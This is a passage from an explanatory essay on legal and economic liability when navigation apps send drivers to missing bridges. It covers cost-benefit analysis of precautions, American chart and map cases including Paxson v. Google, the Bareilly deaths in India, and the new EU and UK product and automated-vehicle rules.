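| Careful driving only | $12,000 | 1.2 | $6,000,000 | $6,012,000 |
| Barrier only | $5,000 | 0.12 | $600,000 | $605,000 |
| Map correction only | $2,000 | 0.056 | $280,000 | $282,000 |
| Barrier and map correction | $7,000 | 0.0028 | $14,000 | $21,000 |
| All three | $7,280 | 0.0014 | $7,000 | $14,280 |

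Once the county has put up the barrier and the developer has corrected the map, the expected loss is $14,000. Careful driving on the remaining 280 trips still saves $7,000 and costs $280. The other precautions are also worth their cost when everyone else has acted. If the developer corrects the map and drivers take care, the barrier saves $133,000 and costs $5,000. If the county puts up the barrier and drivers take care, the correction saves $293,000 and costs $2,000. So none of them can use the others' precautions as an excuse for skipping their own.

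However, a driver doesn't know which of her trips will lead to a missing bridge. With the barrier up, care saves $25 on a trip that does. If care protected her only against missing bridges, it would be worth a dollar a trip only if more than one trip in 25 led to one. It is worthwhile because it also protects her and others from ordinary dangers, such as a stopped car. The developer has a similar problem, since most closure notices concern less dangerous places. But it could spend $2,000 on every notice and still come out ahead if one in 146 concerned a bridge like this.

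### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff developed this into a test for courts in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). The court asks which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result, whereas under the Hand test the court makes that comparison itself.

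The economist Steven Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that the idea of the cheapest cost avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. In the bridge case, the developer looks like the cheapest cost avoider because its $2,000 correction prevents the most harm, but if only the developer acted, the total cost would be $282,000 rather than $14,280.

A developer that had to pay for every crash could offer the county $5,000 for a barrier that would save the developer $266,000. Making one party liable can therefore work if that party can get others to act. The developer can make such a deal with a county, but not with thousands of drivers whose attention it cannot observe.

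### How carefully, and how much

In an earlier article, Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Suppose that care costs x per trip, and that with this much care the probability of a crash is p(x) and the harm is h. The full cost of a trip, apart from fuel and so on, is then

x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, an injurer pays both parts, so he has reason to choose the x that makes the sum smallest. Under negligence, he will also choose this x if the court sets its standard there, because taking less care would make him liable. But he then doesn't pay p(x)h, so he ignores it when deciding how many trips to make. Shavell's example is a taxi driver who takes proper care but doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so his fares are too low and people take too many taxis.

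A route planner's activity level includes how many roads it covers and how readily it sends drivers down them. A court can tell whether a developer ignored a closure notice, but would struggle to decide how many mountain tracks the planner should include. Strict liability leaves that decision to the developer and makes the developer pay for any resulting harm.

Drivers also choose how much to drive. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on harm and levels of care can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss to do so. The choice of rule therefore depends on which side's activity is more important to control. For poorly recorded roads, that is probably the developer's, since the developer can see how old its data is and the driver usually can't.

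One way round this problem is for the injurer to pay damages to the state. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019), two driverless cars collide and each side loses $25,000. If each manufacturer must compensate the people in the other car, it passes this cost on to its own customers, who are compensated for their own losses. Each side ends up bearing $25,000, as it would with no liability. If the manufacturers paid the state instead, each side would bear the full $50,000. By contrast, when a car drives into a river, ordinary strict liability already changes the developer's incentives, because the developer loses nothing in the crash. Paying the state would also leave the victim's family dependent on their own insurance.

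### Five ways to divide the loss

The table assumes that the driver is the person injured and that, except under the fund, the county pays if it negligently leaves the site open. The remaining loss is the $7,000 of expected harm after everyone has taken care.

| Rule | Who has a financial reason to take care | Who bears the remaining loss | What a court must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | County, developer and driver | Driver | What the county and developer did, and what each precaution would have cost and prevented |
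| Strict liability of the developer | County and developer | Developer | The harm, and whether the route caused it |
| Strict liability with a defence of user fault | County, developer and driver | Developer | The same, and whether the driver took reasonable care |
| Comparative fault | County, developer and driver | Driver | Everything needed for negligence, the driver's care, and each party's share of fault |
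| No-fault fund with insurance | Anyone whose contributions depend on precautions | Everyone who contributes | The harm, and whether the fund covers the accident |

A negligence rule works well when several parties can prevent the same accident. As Shavell explains in his 2005 survey, if the county has taken proper care, a negligent developer faces the whole loss. If both were strictly liable and split the loss, each would face only part of it and might take too little care. At this bridge, half of the $133,000 that the barrier saves is still far more than the barrier costs, so splitting the loss would not matter, but it could where the margin is smaller.

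The weakness of negligence is that a court can judge only the precautions it can observe. It may discover that nobody read a closure notice, but not how often the developer compares its map with vehicle traces. A rule that is strict only in name can have the same weakness. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports that American product liability has drifted back towards negligence for defects in design and warnings. For example, someone who claims a design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative existed. The article considers truly strict liability a viable option for AI systems.

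A court has less to establish under strict liability, but it still has to find out whether the driver was following the planner's route. *Acting with AI* (2026), which defends fault-based liability for AI agents, accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of what the person and the system did is genuinely unavailable. But it warns against treating missing evidence as neutral if the developer or the company deploying the system controlled the logs. A court could presume that the route was at fault whenever a developer failed to keep records. The article also treats pure tools as the cases where strict or product liability fits cleanly, and a planner that only gives directions is close to a pure tool.

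In Shavell's model, full compensation removes the driver's reason to take care. This is a weak objection to strict liability in the bridge case, because no payment would make her indifferent to drowning. It is stronger for a scraped car or a missed flight. A defence of user fault restores her financial reason to take care, but its traditional form is harsh because a driver who was slightly careless gets nothing.

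Comparative fault reduces her compensation instead. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), which applies these rules to AI agents, describes a pure version that subtracts her percentage of fault and a modified version that bars recovery if she is more at fault than the defendant. The percentages matter only when people fail to meet the standard of care or courts make mistakes, such as setting that standard incorrectly.

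Jurors may mistakenly assign fault to an AI, which is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73 per cent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, they moved some of its share to the victim or the user.

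Much of this movement came from participants raising every remaining share in proportion, as American courts commonly do when one party can't pay. But in 27 per cent of cases, the victim's or user's share rose by more than a proportional increase would give. One participant, who had given the AI 15 per cent, raised the victim's share from 10 to 25 per cent. For a $5 million loss, this would cut the victim's compensation by $750,000. Real jurors hear evidence and deliberate together, so the effect in court could be smaller. A judge could reduce the effect by telling jurors to count the system's errors as the developer's when the developer is responsible for them.

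A no-fault fund would avoid these disputes by paying every victim of a covered accident. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* cites workers' compensation as a precedent and says nobody has a significant desire to return to lawsuits for workplace injuries. Avoiding lawsuits could save a lot of money. Shavell's survey cites estimates that running the liability system costs at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

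The remaining $7,000, spread over a million trips, would be less than a cent a trip. But if everyone paid the same amount regardless of their precautions, and so neglected them, the loss would be $12 million, or $12 a trip. Contributions therefore need to reflect precautions. For example, developers could pay more if they are slow to process closure notices. Insurers can adjust premiums in the same way if they can observe what their customers do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article about the most advanced AI, argues that if insurers are very effective at reducing certain harms, this is a reason to make developers more liable for them.

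### When liability gives the wrong incentives

Strict liability can lead the developer of a free route planner to drop roads that drivers value. A taxi company can raise its fares to cover the accidents it pays for, but a free planner charges no fare. Suppose that the developer earns 2 cents a trip from advertising, and that a remote road carries 10 cents of expected harm per trip even after good precautions. A strictly liable developer would lose 8 cents a trip and drop the road, even if each driver would pay $3 to use it. Under negligence, a developer that took those precautions would not be liable, so it would keep the road whether it was worth $3 or only 5 cents to each driver. The developer could charge for such routes, or offer them at the driver's own risk with a specific warning.

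A firm that cannot pay full damages has too little reason to take care. With the barrier up and drivers taking care, correcting the map reduces the expected number of crashes from 0.06 to 0.0014. For a firm that can lose at most $30,000, this is worth about $1,760, so it would not spend $2,000 on the correction. The law could require such firms to hold more assets, but this might exclude useful firms. Compulsory insurance works better if insurers can check the firm's precautions. If they can't, full cover could make the firm even less careful.

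Joint and several liability lets a victim collect her full damages from any defendant who is partly at fault. This helps the victim if the developer is bankrupt, but a county with 1 per cent of the fault could have to pay nearly the whole award. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow version for people and companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

Suppliers may stop sharing data if mistakes become expensive. A commercial supplier can charge the developer more, but a volunteer mapping project or a county that publishes closures for free can't easily do so. If the county stopped publishing and nobody else corrected the map, expected harm at the bridge would rise from $7,000 to $300,000, even with the barrier and careful drivers. So it makes sense to hold unpaid suppliers liable only for negligence, such as ignoring a specific report. The developer can be liable for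 other errors, since it chooses its sources and can check one against another.

A developer could also appoint a human supervisor mainly to have someone else to blame. The Hand test helps here if the court asks what the supervisor could realistically have prevented. People monitor reliable systems poorly, so better alarms or a technical block may prevent more harm, with less burden, than her constant vigilance would.

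If the developer employs the supervisor, the law can add her share of fault to the developer's. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which the jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the shares, and the total of 64 per cent crossed the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability. This removes the advantage of hiring someone to take the blame. Adding shares doesn't help if the nominal supervisor is the customer, as when a driver watches over a car that steers itself.

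### The case against heavier developer liability

Heavier liability could delay products that prevent more harm than they cause. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, call manufacturers' concerns about liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment of autonomous vehicles, and conclude that these concerns are justified. If driverless taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do, as the evidence from Waymo suggests for the streets where they operate, delaying them will cause injuries. A manufacturer pays for the crashes its cars cause but receives nothing for those they prevent, unless customers or their insurers pay more for the safer car. Epstein (2019), in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that traditional legal rules encourage innovation, which would weaken the case for replacing them.

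Mistakes by courts can also make developers too cautious. Shavell's survey shows that if courts sometimes find careful firms negligent, firms may take more care than is worthwhile. A map company, for example, might leave out every road that nobody had recently inspected, including the only road to somebody's house. Strict liability avoids disputes about whether the developer was careful, but it brings more claims and gives a company that runs a free service another reason to leave out remote roads.

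The argument that navigation is too ordinary for strict liability is less persuasive. Shavell (2018) explains in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and argues that the second requirement is a mistake. A common activity can cause a great deal of harm in total even if each trip is fairly safe.

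The bridge figures also suggest that strict liability would not necessarily ruin the developer. If everyone takes care, the developer's expected bill is $7,000. It rises to $140,000 if the county leaves the site open, so the developer needs a right to recover money from a negligent county. Strict liability seems reasonable for a paid planner that presents a road as drivable without a specific warning, provided the developer has that right and compensation is reduced in proportion to the driver's own fault. It is less clearly reasonable for a free planner, because the company may find it cheaper to remove a useful road than to insure the people who drive on it.

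## Applying the law to a navigation error

Someone who sues over a navigation error usually has to win every one of several arguments. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, so in that kind of claim she must first show that the thing that misled her was a product, and then that it was defective. In a negligence claim, she must instead show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. In either case, she must show that the defect or carelessness caused her injury, overcome any defence, such as that she was careless herself, and find a defendant whom the law allows her to sue.

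### Why a chart is a product and a mushroom guide is not

American courts faced the first question in a series of cases about Jeppesen, a company that publishes charts for pilots. Jeppesen turned the government's procedures for landing on instruments, which came as text and numbers, into diagrams. In November 1964 an airliner hit a hill near Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. Jeppesen's chart for the airport showed the approach from above and from the side. Every number on it was correct, but the two drawings looked as if they had the same scale, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the chart was defective, because pilots used it for a picture they could take in at a glance and that picture was misleading.

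In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a Jeppesen chart wrongly indicated that an airport in West Virginia had a full instrument landing system. Jeppesen argued that it provided a service, which would have exempted it from product liability. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because Jeppesen mass-produced its charts, unlike an architect who draws up plans for one client. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), a chart left out the highest hill near the landing site, and a California appeals court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider strict liability.

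*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) is the most relevant of these cases for a company that builds a route planner on other people's data. A cargo plane crashed in Alaska because of a faulty government landing procedure, killing all six people on board. Jeppesen said it had reproduced the procedure accurately, but the Ninth Circuit still held it liable, treating the procedure as a faulty component in Jeppesen's product. On this reasoning, a developer can't escape strict liability by showing that an error about a missing bridge came from a supplier's database.

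The same court refused to extend strict liability to the contents of a book in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when deciding which wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that strict liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it, since the threat of it might deter people from sharing ideas. It also found that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass.

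The comparison is not entirely convincing, because someone who uses the guide to identify a mushroom is also using it as a tool. A better distinction may be how much the user can check. Readers are meant to compare the guide's description with the mushroom, whereas a pilot in cloud can't compare the chart with the ground. A driver falls between them. She can see a barrier, but on a dark road without one she depends on the map much as the pilot depends on the chart.

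In *Rosenberg v. Harwood* (2011), a Utah court found that Google had no legal duty to warn Lauren Rosenberg about the walking route it gave her. She had asked Google Maps for directions in Park City, and the route took her along a busy road without pavements, where a car hit her. She sued the driver and Google, and the judge dismissed the claim against Google. He treated Google much like a publisher, since anyone could use its directions, and thought that investigating the safety of every route would be a heavy burden. Google's walking directions carried a caution that pavements might be missing, but Rosenberg said it had not appeared on her phone.

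This decision gives map companies only weak support in a missing-bridge case. It comes from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts. Rosenberg could also see the traffic and the lack of a pavement for herself, and she had no evidence that anyone had told Google about a particular danger on that road. A duty to act on a specific report of a collapsed bridge is much lighter than a duty to inspect every route in the country.

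### Whether an app is a product

According to *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2025), no American appeals court has directly decided whether consumer software is a product. Judges often consult the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of legal experts. The second Restatement gave only tangible examples of products, such as a tyre and an insecticide. The third, published in 1998, also includes intangible things if people distribute and use them much like tangible goods, but it excludes services. Most courts count electricity as a product once it has passed through the customer's meter.

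Trial courts have disagreed about whether the Uber app is a product. In 2020 a California state court held that passengers could not bring product liability claims over sexual assaults because they used the app to obtain a service, a ride. In 2024 a federal court in the same state held that the app was a product and allowed such claims. Sanchez reports a similar split over Snapchat. One court called it more like a service, while the Ninth Circuit, in *Lemmon v. Snap*, treated its maker as a manufacturer when parents complained about a filter that displayed the user's speed.

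A court can avoid this problem by asking whether each feature is a product, as Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did in a large case against social media companies in 2023. She found, for example, that parental controls were enough like tangible goods to count as products. In a navigation app, a screen that hides the age of the data or a reporting tool that doesn't work would probably count too. A false entry for a bridge is less certain to count, because a judge could regard it as content. The chart cases favour counting it, since the defects in Jeppesen's charts lay in what they showed or left out.

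Sanchez would go further and count any app or feature as a product if it has an interface or user experience intended for consumers. Every consumer navigation app has one, so the first step would be easy. But a rule based only on the interface does not address Google's best argument, that the harm came from information rather than from how the app presented it.

The same problem arose in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. She accepted that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in it, but not where they concerned ideas or expression within it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle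 lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, so an appeals court is unlikely to review that distinction in this case.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue the developers in federal court. Its broad definition of an AI system might include a route planner. Even if Congress passed the bill, courts would still have to decide what makes a route defective.

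A map company might also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided. *A Product by Any Other Name?* (Browning, 2024) describes how this immunity defeated early claims against dating apps. *Product Liability and Safety* (Davidson and Brito, 2026) explains that more recent rulings have narrowed the immunity for complaints about an app's design, though Davidson and Brito's firm represents plaintiffs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes using product liability to get around the immunity because it regards such lawsuits as a threat to online speech.

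The defence would have some force if a driver complained that Google had displayed another user's false report of a closure. It is weaker if she complains about the route, because Google's own software, not another user, produced the directions by combining data from many sources.

### Paxson v. Google

The lawsuit over the bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, raises nearly all these questions. On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's birthday party in the dark and rain. His family had moved to the area two years earlier, and he had not been to the house where the party was held before, although it was about ten minutes' drive from his own. His family says that Google Maps sent him towards a bridge over Snow Creek, a large part of which had collapsed in 2013. There was no barrier or lighting. His Jeep went over the edge and fell about 20 feet, and he drowned.

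His widow, Alicia Paxson, sued in Wake County Superior Court on 19 September 2023 (Schoenbaum 2023, Associated Press). She alleges that several people had told Google about the bridge. A Hickory resident used the app's "Suggest an edit" feature to report it on 22 September 2020 and again that November. Both times she received an email saying her suggestion was under review. By the family's account, the map still showed a usable road on the night of the crash, two years after the first report, and in April 2023, six months after Google had been told of the death. Hiru News reports that the error remained until around the time of the lawsuit.

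The five defendants are Google, its parent company Alphabet, Tarde LLC, Hinckley Gauvain LLC and James Tarlton. In Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky's *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners, After Motorist Misguided* (2023), the family's lawyers identify the last three as the owners and responsible parties. The family says that these three failed to repair the bridge, put up proper barriers or ensure that barriers stayed in place. The road was private. According to the state highway patrol, neither state nor local officials maintained the bridge, and the company that originally developed the area had dissolved.

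In *Can Google Maps be held liable for negligence?*, Wasser asks whether GPS technology is a product or a service for the purposes of strict liability. The question matters less in North Carolina than in most states, because a state statute rules out strict liability in product cases. The family has to prove carelessness either way, and its main claims are for negligence, gross negligence and wilful or wanton conduct.

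The reports to Google are the strongest evidence of carelessness. Techdirt's *Can Google Be Held Liable For Man Who Died Following Google Maps* (2023) agrees that Google should have responded better to users, but doubts that its failure amounted to negligence. That doubt is harder to share if the family can prove that Google left two detailed reports pending for about two years, since checking them would have taken one phone call or a look at a recent photograph. It would be reasonable if Google had received only one vague report the week before.

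The family also says Google should have noticed from its traffic data that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013. Even if only one vehicle had normally crossed every three days, nine years without a crossing would mean almost 1,100 missing trips. The lawsuit doesn't show what data Google had about the road, so this argument depends on evidence that Google would have to produce.

To prove causation, the family must show that Paxson was following Google's route, which his phone or Google's records may confirm. Google could argue that the real cause was the owners' neglect, which left the road without a barrier. But an accident can have several legal causes, and another person's wrongdoing is less likely to excuse a defendant who could foresee it. The reports had warned of an unguarded gap in the road.

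The most dangerous defence is contributory negligence. In most American states, a driver who was 10 per cent at fault would lose 10 per cent of his compensation, but in North Carolina he would usually lose all of it. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023) points out that Google could use this defence, and that the bridge's owners might be liable even if Google is not. Techdirt suggests that the car's position could mean Paxson was driving quite fast, but his family's lawyers say he was driving cautiously.

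This is probably one reason the family alleges more than ordinary negligence. In North Carolina, a defendant whose gross negligence or wilful conduct helped cause an injury can't rely on the injured person's ordinary carelessness as a defence. So the family's whole claim could depend on whether the failure to read reports was reckless or merely careless.

News outlets do not appear to have reported any judgment, dismissal or settlement in the case by early October 2026, though a court may have acted without attracting coverage, or the parties may have settled privately. The case clearly shows what an American claim over a missing bridge looks like, but it does not yet provide a precedent.

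### Suing a public authority, and relying on a warning

No public body owned the bridge in Hickory, but public bodies own most bridges, and they may be harder to sue than Google. American governments can be sued for negligence only as far as they have agreed to by statute. The federal government and many states have agreed, with exceptions. A common exception protects discretionary decisions, meaning choices that weigh policy considerations such as cost and convenience.

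Suppose a county has money to replace three of ten bridges and must choose which. A court will usually defer to that choice, even if one of the other seven falls. But if the county's own rules require a barrier within a day of any collapse, and an employee forgets to order one, the failure involved no policy choice for a court to defer to. A county that writes down a firm rule about barriers may therefore make itself easier to sue, which discourages counties from writing such rules. The state could address this by imposing the rule on every county.

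The law may also limit the damages from a successful claim. North Carolina lets people bring claims for the negligence of state employees before a special commission, but generally limits compensation to $1 million per injured person. Some states also require written notice of a claim within months, so a family that spends its first year pursuing the map company may be too late to pursue the road authority.

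Map companies often use disclaimers to try to limit their liability. Google tells users in its terms that actual conditions may differ from the map, that they should exercise "independent judgment", and that they use the service at their own risk. If the app is a product, such terms give little protection in the United States, because under the third Restatement the seller of a new product can't use them to defeat a claim for personal injury. In a negligence claim, their effect varies by state, though courts often refuse to let a company excuse its own gross negligence. A passenger who never used the app has not agreed to the terms.

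A disclaimer may still count as a warning. If a court asks whether the driver was careful, the developer can say that it told her to watch the road. But the warning in Google's terms is the same for a motorway and for a bridge that residents have reported twice, so it gives her no more reason to slow down at the bridge than on the motorway.

### The deaths near Bareilly

A very similar accident in India led to a criminal investigation. On 24 November 2024, three men died when their car fell from an incomplete bridge into the Ramganga river near Bareilly, Uttar Pradesh. Floods had carried away part of the bridge. Police said that the men had been following a navigation app that didn't show the damage, and that the approach had no proper barriers or warning signs.

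The police opened a case against four engineers from the state's Public Works Department and an unnamed Google Maps official on suspicion of culpable homicide, a serious crime that falls short of murder. Google expressed sympathy to the families and said it was cooperating with the authorities. Opening a case starts an investigation and doesn't mean anyone is guilty.

A criminal case can put pressure on officials who might be hard to reach through a civil court, and the police, unlike a bereaved family, can demand records. Criminal law fits the map company less well. It generally requires an individual who knew of the danger or was reckless about it, but a false entry can survive on a map because nobody in particular was responsible for checking it. Naming an unidentified "official" shows the difficulty. The engineers are easier to identify, since a department usually has a record of who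 was in charge of a bridge. But a junior engineer may have asked for a barrier and been refused the money, in which case she would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

*Krone-Verlag* (2021), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, resembled the mushroom case. An Austrian newspaper's health column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

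The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) defines "product" to include software, whether the user installs it on a device or reaches it over the internet. This resolves whether software is a product, a question that still divides American trial courts. The preamble lists applications and AI systems as examples and treats a software developer as a manufacturer. The directive keeps the limit that information is not a product, so its rules don't apply to the content of an e-book or a media file.

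The directive covers apps supplied commercially, even if users don't pay for them. It exempts free and open-source software only if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A volunteer who publishes a route planner is therefore probably exempt, but a company that puts the volunteer's code into its own app is not.

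A further rule covers road data. A "related service" is a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions, and the directive treats it as a component if it is within the manufacturer's control. The directive gives the continuous supply of traffic data in a navigation system as an example. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* shows that this example was already in the European Commission's 2022 proposal. The service is still within the manufacturer's control if a third party supplies the data with the manufacturer's authorisation, so a developer that buys its closure notices is in much the same position as Jeppesen was in *Brocklesby*.

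This example is in some tension with the exclusion of information, since a closure notice is both information and part of the supply of traffic data. The sensible reading is that the rules exclude information that a person reads before deciding what to do, as with a newspaper column, but cover information that a product needs to work. On that reading, a planner that sends a driver to a missing bridge would be a defective product, while a website that merely displays a picture of an old map probably wouldn't be. The Court of Justice has yet to decide this, and a defendant will certainly raise it, especially about the permanent parts of a map, which the traffic example doesn't include.

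A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, how the maker presented the product, how people can be expected to use it, and how other products likely to be used with it could foreseeably affect it. The court doesn't ask whether the manufacturer was careless, but it can consider something similar, because the safety people are entitled to expect depends partly on how long the manufacturer has had to learn of a hazard. Nobody is entitled to expect a navigation app to account for a bridge that collapsed ten minutes ago, so an app that missed it would probably not be defective. Users can reasonably expect more after the first report of the collapse, and more still after two years.

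Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which could be very hard when all the records are on the developer's servers. The directive helps them in two ways. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The defendant can ask for evidence too, such as the driver's phone. And in several situations the court must presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

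- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- It presumes either or both if proof would be excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

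The defendant can try to rebut each presumption. A developer might use its logs to show that the driver had left the suggested route a mile before the river.

The old rules let a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably appeared after the product went on sale. This defence could have helped map companies, because the bridge may still have been standing when the driver installed the app. The directive removes the defence where the defect comes from a related service, software or a lack of safety updates, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may abolish this defence in some circumstances. This argument wouldn't help much with bridges, since checking whether one exists doesn't require advanced science.

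If the injured person was also at fault, the court can reduce or refuse compensation. But the manufacturer can't pay less because a third party, such as a road authority, contributed to the harm. Nor can it limit its liability to the injured person through a disclaimer in an app's terms or any other contract. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and some loss of data, so a driver who misses a flight because an app wrongly showed a road as closed can't use the directive to recover the fare.

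The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. Each member state must write them into its own law by the same date. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. This distinction will be hard to apply to apps that change every few weeks. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. A major redesign after that date would therefore probably bring an app under the new rules, but a routine correction to the map might not.

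### What European AI law adds

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault, including those that the product liability rules don't cover, such as a claim against a taxi company that told its drivers to follow the app whatever they saw.

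The AI Act's duties on human oversight hardly apply to ordinary navigation. They require makers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The Act also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, which could cover software that controls traffic lights, but an app that suggests a route to a driver doesn't manage traffic in that sense. Some route planners may not count as AI systems under the Act at all, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Dijkstra's algorithm seems to be a clear example of such software, while a planner that uses a trained model to predict travel times might be covered.

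Self-driving cars are also largely outside the oversight duties, since the EU regulates their safety through its vehicle approval system. The AI Act leaves it to later rules under that system to take the Act's requirements into account. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Once they do, they could help some claimants indirectly, because courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement.

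### Moving responsibility out of the driver's seat

The United Kingdom has left the EU, so the new directive doesn't apply in Great Britain. The main statute there on strict liability for products, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers "goods" and electricity and predates downloadable apps. It is uncertain whether the Act covers software supplied by itself. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the subject.

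Parliament has taken a different approach to self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or watching it. The safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, normally the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the entity does not meet its obligations, the regulator can fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Giving the regulator false or misleading safety information can be a crime.

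The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, such as speeding or passing a red light. She must stay fit to drive and is still responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition. The car may signal her to take over, and once she has had enough time to do so, she has a driver's responsibilities again. Some vehicles will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will have to oversee their journeys.

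Victims get compensation mainly under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims, who can include the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Victims don't have to find out whether the map, the sensors or the planner failed.

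So if an authorised car drove itself into the gap left by a missing bridge, its passengers could claim from the insurer, and the authorised entity would have to explain to the regulator why the car had not stopped. But the 2024 Act doesn't change the position of a woman who drives an ordinary car into the same gap while following directions from an app on her phone, or that of the company behind the app, because she is driving. It also leaves the driver responsible in a car like George McGee's Tesla, which needed constant supervision.

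Ministers are bringing the 2024 Act into force in stages. Section 93, on digital traffic restrictions, has applied since May 2026, but the government doesn't expect the full authorisation system to be running until the second half of 2027. A separate permit scheme in the Act is meant to let companies try out driverless taxi and bus services sooner.

### The missing bridge under American and European law

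Suppose the earlier case of the drowned passenger happens in spring 2027, two months after the flood. The county has not put up a barrier, and the supplier of the planner's data has not read the closure notice. The passenger's family sues. Both the app and the data service came onto the market in January 2027, so the new rules apply in Europe.

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
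| Is the planner a product? | Unsettled | Yes, because it is software |
| What must the family prove about the error? | Carelessness, or a defect if the state allows strict liability | A defect, with the help of presumptions |
| Can the developer blame the supplier's data? | Perhaps in a negligence claim, but not under *Brocklesby* | No, if it authorised the supply of the data |
| Does the county's fault reduce what the developer pays the family? | In some states | No |
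| Do the app's terms protect the developer? | Sometimes, in a negligence claim | No |

In an American negligence claim, the supplier is the easiest of the private companies to sue, because it had the notice for 52 days. It will argue that it owed no duty to someone who never dealt with it. The developer can say that it had no notice, so the family would look for evidence that the developer knew the supplier was often late. If the state allows strict liability and the court follows the chart cases, the family only needs to show that the route was defective and led to the death. But if the court follows *Rosenberg*, the claim against the developer may end before anyone sees the developer's records.

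The passenger did nothing wrong, so even North Carolina's harsh contributory negligence rule shouldn't affect his family's claim. The rule could defeat the driver's claim for her own injuries if she was driving slightly too fast.

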